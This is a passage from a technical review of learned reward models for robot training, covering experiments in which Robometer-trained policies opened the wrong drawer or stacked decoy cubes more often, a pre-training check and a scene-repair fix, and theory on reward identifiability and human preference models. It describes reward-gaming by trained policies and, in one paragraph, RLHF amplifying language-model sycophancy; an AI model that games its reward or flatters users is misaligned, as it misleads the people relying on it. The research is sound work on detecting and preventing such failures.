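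The ratio is only as reliable as the panel's scores. RoboReward, Robometer and LRM are all fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL, and every system tested in the mismatch benchmark reported false progress for the wrong object. A panel of such models could also give a 5 to an attempt with the wrong object, and the ratio would then be close to 1 for a policy that had learned nothing useful. A person or a simulator that checks which object moved would be a safer panel member. The survey also recommends measuring the reward model's own error on attempts from the start and end of training, using the same labelling method for both. With reliable labels, this would expose a mistake that all the models share.

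According to the survey, whose search for papers ended in early July 2026, robotics researchers had not yet deliberately searched for behaviour that a learned judge wrongly accepts. In October, Luo and colleagues published experiments in which they trained policies using RoboReward and Robometer as reward models and counted the wrong-object failures.

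## Training that made a robot open the wrong drawer more often

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer as the reward model. The arm's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Developers usually check that a reward model scores successes above failures and that the success rate rises during training, and both were true here.

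### The drawer experiment

The upper drawer is partly open at the start of each attempt. The simulator records how far every drawer moves, and the researchers used these records to sort attempts into three classes:

- **Success:** the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open.
- **Wrong-object failure:** the middle drawer does not get that far, and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
- **Other failure:** anything else, which usually means that the arm achieved little.

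The robot used a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of movements. It first learned by copying demonstrations, without a learned reward. After this training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

Luo and colleagues then trained the part of the network that refines the noise, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy through many small updates. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts, or 5,040 in total. At the end of each attempt, Robometer received the instruction and eight camera frames. The reward was Robometer's estimate, at the last frame, of the probability that the robot had succeeded.

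For the control, the researchers repeated the training with a ground-truth reward, the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. The starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts stayed the same, so a difference in the results would come from the reward. They tested every trained policy from the same 512 random seeds. They also tried RoboReward-8B and the training recipe that Liang and colleagues had published for Robometer. The table shows changes in percentage points:

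| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend about 3 to 5 points either side of these figures, so the 1.6-point difference is compatible with no change. Before training, 100 attempts would include about 17 successes, 14 wrong-object failures and 69 other failures. After training with Robometer, they would include about 27 successes, 25 wrong-object failures and 48 other failures. After training with the ground truth, the figures would be 31, 16 and 53.

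All five Robometer runs raised both rates. Three more runs with each reward, on a second machine, gave similar results. Over all eight runs, the wrong-object failure rate was 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with the ground-truth reward, and the success rate was 4.5 points lower. The effect appeared at every threshold the researchers tried from 5 to 40 mm, not only at 20 mm.

The published recipe penalizes the robot for each step, adds Robometer's progress estimate to the reward, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In stored drawer attempts from another part of the study, the estimated probability crossed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It also crossed earlier in the wrong-object failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 in successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore often ended the penalties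 sooner than opening the right one.

Luo and colleagues also compared attempts from the same seeds before and after five Robometer runs that started from a second policy, which had already trained on learned rewards. Most of the new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously failed in other ways (189), and only 45 came from successes. Another 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes, as did 50 wrong-object failures. Training therefore mostly replaced attempts that achieved little with attempts that opened a drawer, sometimes the wrong one.

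The researchers also ran policies from the main experiment on a physical Franka Research 3 arm, with a cabinet of the same dimensions and no further training. They tested the starting policy in 120 trials and three trained policies per reward in 40 trials each:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
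| Trained with ground truth | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The robots trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than they completed the task. The size of the 14.2-point gap between the two rewards is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 25 points. However, every Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in at least 9 of its 40 trials, while no ground-truth policy did so in more than 5.

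This is not reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* if only completed tasks count. But opening the wrong drawer may be worse than doing nothing, for example if it holds medicines or knives, and the policy may then have become worse overall.

### Why both usual checks passed

The first check measures how often a reward model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. This measure, called AUROC, is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing. Robometer scored 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, but when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures only, it scored 0.539, little better than guessing.

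The overall figure is a weighted average of the scores for the two kinds of failure:

A = λ·A_wrong + (1 − λ)·A_other

Here, λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ is 72/424, or about 0.17. Robometer's score against other failures was 0.914, which gives

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Most of the figure comes from the easy comparisons between a success and an attempt that achieved little. If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, A_wrong would be 0, but the overall figure would still be 0.76.

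Something close to this happened with the second starting policy. Across all the attempts Luo and colleagues collected in that experiment, before and during training, Robometer scored 0.813 overall but 0.372 when comparing successes with wrong-object failures, which means that it usually ranked the wrong drawer higher.

These low figures are consistent with the rescoring of the videos under other instructions, where Robometer's scores did not track which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward-8B had the same problem. Under the instruction "open the top drawer", it scored attempts that opened the middle drawer 4.91 out of 5 on average, and attempts that opened the top drawer 4.83.

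The second check, a rising success rate, does not show how the remaining failures have changed. In the main experiment, failures of all kinds fell from about 83% of attempts to 73%, while wrong-object failures rose from 14% to 25%. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

### How optimization reweights what a policy already does

Wrong-object failures increased even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about training with a *KL penalty*, which discourages a policy from moving away from its starting behaviour.

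Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces a trajectory τ, and π(τ) the probability that the trained policy does. The KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average of log[π(τ) / π₀(τ)] over the trained policy's trajectories

It is zero if the two policies behave identically. If the trained policy keeps half of the starting policy's behaviour, by probability, and drops the rest, every remaining trajectory becomes twice as likely and the divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Training with the penalty maximizes

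(average reward under π) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀)

The number β sets how heavily training penalizes changes to the policy. A large β means weak optimization, because even a small change must raise the reward a lot to outweigh the penalty.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, compare this to updating a belief. The starting policy is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the best policy is the updated belief:

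π_β(τ) = π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Each trajectory's new probability is its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward r(τ), divided by Z. Z is the average of that factor under the starting policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives

r(τ) = β·log[π_β(τ) / π₀(τ)] + β·log Z

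When this replaces r in the training objective, the terms containing π₀ cancel and leave

β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best choice is π = π_β.

To find the effect on an outcome such as opening the wrong drawer, add up the new probabilities of all the trajectories that end that way. If p₀(c) is the original share of outcome c, its new share is

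p_β(c) = p₀(c) × (average of exp(r/β) within c) / (average of exp(r/β) over all attempts)

Under weak optimization, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The new share is then approximately

p₀(c) × [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β]

where r̄_c is the outcome's average reward and r̄ is the average over all attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, even if another outcome scores higher still.

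On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. These figures imply an average of about 0.18 for other failures. With β = 5, the approximation gives:

| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.8% | 66.8% |

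Successes grow by 6.4% of their original share and wrong-object failures by 5.8%. The small difference between their scores hardly matters, because both take share from the low-scoring majority. Robometer scored wrong-object failures below successes, but it would have had to score them below 0.32 to stop them from growing.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, agreement becomes more common if answers that agree earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. It also shows that the size of the change depends on how varied the original behaviour is. If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, reweighting has very little agreement to amplify. By the same reasoning, if a robot never reached for the upper drawer, reweighting with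 Robometer could not make it start, although real training can also produce new behaviour.

### How well the formula fits real training

In the main drawer runs, the researchers set a target for the KL divergence of each update rather than an explicit penalty for leaving the starting policy, so the formula describes an idealized version of the training. The difference may be small in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which discusses language models, notes that PPO already limits change at each step.

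To test the formula's fit, Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until their average reward rose as much as it had in training. For Robometer, this predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the eight training runs produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2. The calculation was less accurate for another reward, a small classifier that the researchers had trained to recognize successful drawer openings, where it predicted a 33-point increase in success, about twice what training achieved. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

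Stronger optimization can change the result, because the exponential factor then gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring attempts. The researchers studied this in a simpler setting, where they froze the diffusion policy and trained only the choice among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise. For the drawer task, the trained policy is a list of 24 probabilities, so they could calculate the best list almost directly.

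In two of these runs with Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. With the ground-truth reward, the same method reached 54 and 58 successes. Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of fall in true reward in language models. Here it happened because the noise sequences that scored highest mostly made the robot open the wrong drawer.

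The formula covers both patterns. Success and wrong-object failures can rise together if most failures score low, but further optimization can replace successes with wrong-object failures if those failures score highest. Across 26 settings of the simpler method, covering two tasks and two reward models, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. These predictions used the reward gain each run had reached, so the researchers could not have made them in full before training.

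### Predictions made before training

A stacking task was a harder test of the explanation. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or a slightly different red. The starting policy had learned by imitating 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes usually changed which one it stacked.

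If training makes the robot favour the second position, it will stack the decoy more often when the decoy is there and less often when the target is there. The difference between the average scores of decoy stacks and target stacks matters much more than the overall average. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used.

Luo and colleagues recorded a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it, then ran Robometer training three times per arrangement:

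| Arrangement | Average score, target stacks | Average score, decoy stacks | Predicted change in decoy stacks | Decoy stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red and blue decoys | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

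All three predictions were correct. Training on the ground truth eliminated decoy stacks in every arrangement, so the rise to 69% came from Robometer. In the other two arrangements, Robometer training also raised success to 88% and 84%. The first two rows use the same reward model, starting policy and cubes, with the cubes' positions swapped. The reward was harmful in one and effective in the other, a difference that a single accuracy figure for Robometer could not have shown.

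The third arrangement is the most informative. When the decoy was near-red, Robometer scored decoy stacks higher than target stacks, so a separate calculation for each colour would have predicted more decoy stacks after training with that decoy. But the policy chose much the same position whichever decoy was present, and Robometer scored stacks of the blue decoy very low. The average reward across the two colours was therefore higher for the target's position, and the robot learned to choose that position even when the decoy was near-red.

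### A check to run before training

The condition depends only on what the starting policy does and how the reward model scores it, so a developer can test it before training:

1. Run the starting policy on a set of test attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average for the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

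The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person could label the videos by hand. In the Franka arm's 120 trials before reinforcement learning, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have given a warning. Robometer gave successes an average of only 0.34, but there were just 13 successes and 10 wrong-object failures to compare.

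Luo and colleagues tried the check in nine studies, and it gave the right answer in all of them. They made seven of those predictions before training. The evidence is fairly narrow, because four of the five drawer studies used the same starting policy and all four stacking studies used another.

The last step also requires judgement. On the drawer task, wrong-object failures can replace any other attempt, so their score should be compared with the overall average. The same comparison would have produced a false alarm in the second stacking arrangement, where decoy stacks scored 0.52 and the overall average was 0.34. The researchers avoided this because they had studied how the starting policy chose a cube. A developer with a more complicated task may not know which behaviours will replace which.

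### Putting the other objects back

If a robot earns reward for moving an object that the instruction does not name, one remedy is to hide that movement from the reward model. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues used the simulator's stored state for each of the eight frames to return every unnamed object to its initial position and render the frame again. They left the robot and the named objects where they were. Robometer then scored the new images with the original instruction. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images showed the arm beside a cabinet whose upper drawer had not moved.

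On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Before training on the new reward, the researchers ran the check, which predicted no amplification. After training, success had risen by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same as with the ground truth. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

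Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything did not help, so the benefit came from putting the objects back. Several simpler fixes also failed:

- **Training more gently.** With the second starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success rose by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points at the same stages. Stopping early would have reduced the harm but also given up most of the benefit.
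- **Subtracting the score for the other drawer.** The researchers scored each video under both instructions and took the difference. The result ranked successes above wrong-object failures in only 19% of pairs, because naming the upper drawer had raised the scores of attempts that opened the middle one.
- **Giving no reward if an unnamed object moved.** Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer by more than 1 mm. Training on this rule cut the number of successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

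Starting from the second policy, training on the success classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result. However, the classifier needed 384 labelled attempts at this one task, and a general-purpose reward model is supposed to make such labelling unnecessary.

### What the repair leaves open

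The repair requires a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene, and someone must specify which objects the instruction names. It does not work directly for training on a physical robot, because nobody can photograph the scene as it would have looked with the other drawer closed. In both of these tasks, the simulator could also compute the ground truth, and using that worked about as well. The repair would be most useful for tasks where success is hard to define in code but the relevant objects are easy to list.

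The new images could also hide real damage. If the arm knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer, and the instruction did not mention the glass, the new images would show the glass standing. The reward model could not penalize the accident, even if it would have detected it in the original video. Instructions such as "clear the table" raise a different problem, because they do not name the objects the robot should move.

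The evidence covers only two simulated tasks, one of them repeated on hardware, and most comparisons use three to five training runs per reward. The starting policies also made many wrong-object errors, partly because half of the stacking demonstrations showed the wrong cube. If a policy rarely made such errors, training would have fewer of them to amplify. The experiments show that the effect can be large, but not how common it is among robots trained this way.

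### How this fits with the RoboReward result

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, more accurate reward models produced more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The drawer results are compatible with this because the correlation compares several reward models and measures only success, whereas Luo and colleagues looked at the different outcomes produced by a single reward model. Success also rose in their main experiments.

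Lee and colleagues used three Robomimic benchmark tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The standard versions have only one object to pick up, so the robot cannot make the equivalent of a wrong-drawer error. They measured accuracy as the average error over held-out attempts, which can also hide a large error on one kind of failure, much as the overall AUROC did.

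RoboReward-8B came first on its own benchmark, but on the drawer task it gave wrong-object failures an average of about 4.8 out of 5, the same as successes. Lee and colleagues' scoring instructions for their training data give handling the wrong object as an example of a 1. Other failures also scored high, at about 3.9, but training still favoured the wrong drawer because 4.8 was above the average for all attempts. A developer could reasonably start with the reward model that has the lowest benchmark error, but would still need to compare its scores for each kind of failure the robot already makes.

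## What more feedback of the same kind cannot determine

In the cube tasks, a reward for size and a reward for colour fitted every comparison equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind would not have separated them. A reward is *partially identifiable* when even unlimited feedback narrows it down only to a set of candidates. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which candidates remain for several common kinds of feedback. Unlike the distribution shift that Fluri and colleagues analyse, this problem remains even if the data cover every possible behaviour.

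### When several rewards fit the same feedback

The theory treats a kind of feedback as a function f that turns a reward into data. For comparisons, f(R) is the probability of each answer to each possible question. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the two rewards give every answer the same probability, and no amount of that feedback can tell them apart. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same best policy. For example, doubling R never changes which policy is best.

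Adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. This is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, but many robot tasks end when the robot succeeds, and there the constant can change which behavior is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step fits the same comparisons, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

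A judge who never makes mistakes can convey less than one who sometimes does. Suppose a robot can leave a glass alone, which is worth 0, or make a quick grab that breaks it half the time. A broken glass is worth −10. If a successful grab is worth 11, grabbing averages 0.5 and is the better choice. If it is worth 9, grabbing averages −0.5 and the robot should leave the glass alone. In both cases, a perfect judge says that a successful grab is better than leaving the glass, which is better than breaking it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, how often a fallible judge makes mistakes also shows how far apart the values are. But that judge would wrongly prefer the untouched glass to the successful grab only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the grab is worth 11, and once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Measuring that difference would take too many comparisons to be practical, and real mistakes may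 not follow the formula.

### When the surroundings change

Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback they study determine a best policy, as long as the robot stays in the environment where people gave the feedback. The main exception is error-free comparisons of clips. The guarantee is much weaker if the same action can have different consequences later, as when a robot moves from a simulator to a real table.

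In an invented example, a robot learns from demonstrations whether to slide a cup across a table. One slide in ten sends the cup over the edge. The demonstrations reveal only how good sliding is on average, so these two rewards fit equally well:

| | Cup arrives | Cup falls | Average, 10% of cups fall | Average, 50% of cups fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −10 | −0.1 | −4.5 |
| Alternative reward | −1 | 8 | −0.1 | 3.5 |

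On a more slippery table where half the cups fall, the alternative reward strongly favours sliding. By a general theorem, if actions have different consequences in a new environment, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits the original data and gives that average in the new environment. The theorem requires that the reward can depend on an action's outcome, as it does here.

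Comparing a clip of a fall with a clip of a safe arrival would rule out the alternative reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of feedback leaves fewer possible rewards than either kind alone, provided that each rules out some rewards the other does not. But if no cup fell in training, the comparisons contain no information about how bad a fall is.

Most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguities in the reward within one environment, so the paper suggests collecting data in several. For the cubes, this meant pooling tasks with opposite colours. *CRED* (2026) applies the idea to robot preference learning by designing the environments in which people compare trajectories. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes planning for the worst reward that still fits the feedback, which a developer can do when no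 new data are available. Its framework also measures how much the ambiguity could reduce performance. The approach resembles Zhu and colleagues' pessimism, but it deals with uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data.

### Potential-based shaping

Some changes alter the reward for almost every step without ever changing which policy is best. *Potential-based shaping* gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward r for a step from s to s′ with

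r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, and any state that ends the attempt has a potential of 0.

Suppose a cube can be on the table, in the gripper or in the bowl, and putting it in the bowl earns 10 points and ends the attempt. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 5 when the cube is in the gripper and 0 otherwise:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the cube | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
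| Keep holding it | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Put it back on the table | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Place it in the bowl | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |

Grasping the cube and placing it in the bowl has a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 under the shaped one. Grasping it and putting it back has a return of 0 under both. Under the shaped reward, the robot gets credit for the grasp early, which can speed up learning, but it loses that credit if it lets go without finishing.

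A plain bonus of 4.5 per grasp would not have this protection. The robot could earn a return of about 23.7 by endlessly grasping the cube and putting it back, but only 13.5 by placing it in the bowl at once.

Comparisons of whole attempts from the same starting point cannot distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, but this ambiguity is harmless, even in a new environment. Short clips can distinguish them, since a clip of the grasp alone earns 0 under the original reward and 4.5 under the shaped one. If people judged clips by adding up the original rewards, they would be indifferent between a clip that ends with a firm grasp and one that ends with a miss. Few people would be, so it is unclear what they are judging.

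### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

Most methods use the Bradley-Terry formula in its usual form, which assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues call this sum the *partial return*, R. They propose that people instead judge how good the robot's decisions were. Let V\*(s) be the best return achievable from state s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the best return achievable after taking action a there. The difference is how much the action gives up. A clip's *regret* adds up these losses:

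regret = sum over all steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(−regret₁) / (exp(−regret₁) + exp(−regret₂))

When actions have predictable results, the regret equals V\*(first state) − [R + V\*(last state)]. It therefore includes the values of the states where the clip starts and ends, which the partial return, R, leaves out.

The formulas give different predictions for two clips of a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Both clips start five steps from the goal and last two steps. In the first, the robot moves towards the goal and ends three steps from it. In the second, it moves away and ends seven steps from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Their regrets are −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, so the regret formula gives the first clip a 98% chance.

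To test which formula fits people's preferences better, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rewards in a simple delivery game. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction penalty was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the typical probability given to people's actual answers was roughly 57% for regret and 54% for partial return. Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual choices well.

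The regret formula also produced better policies than the partial-return formula when there were few comparisons, but both produced near-optimal policies with large datasets. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial-return method. It did worse than acting at random without them.

A small robotics study also casts doubt on the assumption that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the total reward displayed above each one. In pairs like those the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper does not report how common such pairs were. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a simulated judge compare whole trajectories in their tests of reward repair, partly because labels based on the summed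 rewards of short clips do not match human judgements.

The regret formula also makes the strong assumption that people can recognize a good decision. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires them to know or estimate how each action affects future rewards, and proposes a model between the two. The assumption is plausible for a van on a small map, but less so for a robot arm whose motors and grip the judge does not understand.

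### What happens when the formula is wrong

If people judge decisions but the software models them as adding up rewards, it learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), instead of the reward (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*). The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any other.

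Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because the advantage is the true reward shaped with V\* as the potential. This may explain why the usual formula works so well in practice even though it poorly describes how people form preferences.

A learned advantage contains errors, which matter most when the robot can choose when to finish. If the learned scores for grasping a cube and putting it back add up to slightly more than 0, a policy that maximizes the total score will repeat the cycle forever. If every such cycle adds up to less than 0, the policy will always try to end the attempt, even in a task that should continue.

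In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned scores as rewards with taking the highest-scoring action at each step. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best cycle's total score correctly predicted which approach did better. Adding zero-reward steps after each attempt reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Training people to fit the formula

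Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the delivery game. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret shifted their choices towards that measure. Calculating either measure requires the true reward, which a real developer would not know, so this only tests whether people can be influenced.

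Teaching people to calculate either partial return or regret also worked, with ten people per group. When the researchers moved them to a new game with a spaceship, the partial return training still had an effect, but the regret training did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Untrained people were also already closer to the regret formula, which left less room for improvement.

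The easiest change was to reword the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on how well regret predicted the answers, though each group had only nine people.

People trained to use partial return in the original game followed the formula more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers produced good policies less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. Their suggestion to ask people about both outcomes and decisions is more promising. With a lottery, judging outcomes reveals that winning is better than losing, and judging decisions reveals that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

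### When a means becomes an end

People may also prefer a clip because it ends in a promising state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that mistaking a state's promise for reward can make a policy stop at an intermediate step.

Their example has three states, which could describe a robot that waits for cubes, holds a cube and places it in a bowl. The reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for holding a cube and M for placing it. At each step of waiting, a new cube arrives with a small probability ε. The robot can hold a cube for any number of steps, but after placing one it has to wait again. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step over a long period.

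Now suppose the proxy reward is correct except that it gives M/20 for holding a cube. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bonus is 1 point per step. A robot that places every cube spends 1/1.02 of its time waiting and 0.01/1.02 in each of the other two states, so its average proxy reward is

(0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 20) / 1.02 ≈ 0.21

A robot that never lets go of its first cube does much better by the proxy and much worse in reality:

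| | Holds the first cube forever | Places every cube |
|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward per step | 1 | 0.21 |
| Average true reward per step | −1 | 0.19 |

With this bonus, holding on earns more reward than finishing whenever the chance of a new cube is below 1 in 19 per step. The bonus is a twentieth of the reward for finishing, but the robot can collect it at every step and can finish only rarely. In general, the failure requires a valuable final state that the robot cannot revisit often, and a promising intermediate state where it can remain.

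Ordinary reward learning can create such a bonus. Suppose people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, and compare single steps from the same starting state. Marklund and colleagues prove that reward learning with the usual formula then treats each state's value as its reward. In the cube example with ε = 0.01, the resulting policy would hold on to the cube for any M above about 1.01.

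This can be reconciled with the finding that a learned advantage is mostly harmless. The advantage subtracts the value of the state the robot was already in, so the robot gets no further credit for staying somewhere promising. The reward in Marklund and colleagues' example depends only on the current state, so it cannot make that subtraction.

The paper points to a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching a key. A robot that receives a progress score at every step could have the same incentive to stop partway. Rewarding the change in progress instead would remove most of that incentive, because standing still would earn nothing.

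### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Casper and colleagues point out that more informative feedback usually takes more effort to give. Comparisons are quick, but they do not directly show how strongly a person prefers one option to another. In one of their examples, an evaluator always values one kind of action at 1. The evaluator values a second kind at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, because they overlook its merits. The second kind is worth 4 on average but loses 60% of its comparisons with the first. Numerical scores would capture the difference, though people use numerical scales inconsistently.

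The table shows how these limits apply to the kinds of feedback used to train robots. The last column lists information that could settle the question when more of the same feedback might not.

| Feedback | What it conveys | What it leaves open | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success label | Whether the attempt met the goal | How a failed attempt went wrong, and whether a successful one caused damage | Separate labels for each kind of failure and for side effects |
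| Progress score | How far the attempt seemed to get | Whether the robot used the right object, and whether partial progress has any value in itself | Scores for the same video under a different instruction, and a judgement of stopping partway |
| Comparison | Which of two clips the person prefers | The reason, the strength of the preference, and whether the person judged outcomes or decisions | Clips in which the possible reasons conflict, and separate questions about outcomes and decisions |
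| Comparison with a reason | Which feature the person believes decided the choice | What the words refer to if several features always occur together, and whether the stated reason is the real one | Clips that change only the named feature |
| Instruction | The task and usually the objects involved | How fast, gently or carefully to act, and what the robot must not disturb | Measurable limits, such as a maximum force, and examples of the right action on the wrong object |
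| Correction | The direction in which one attempt should change | How far to go, and what should stay the same | The person's judgement of the corrected attempt, including anything that became worse |
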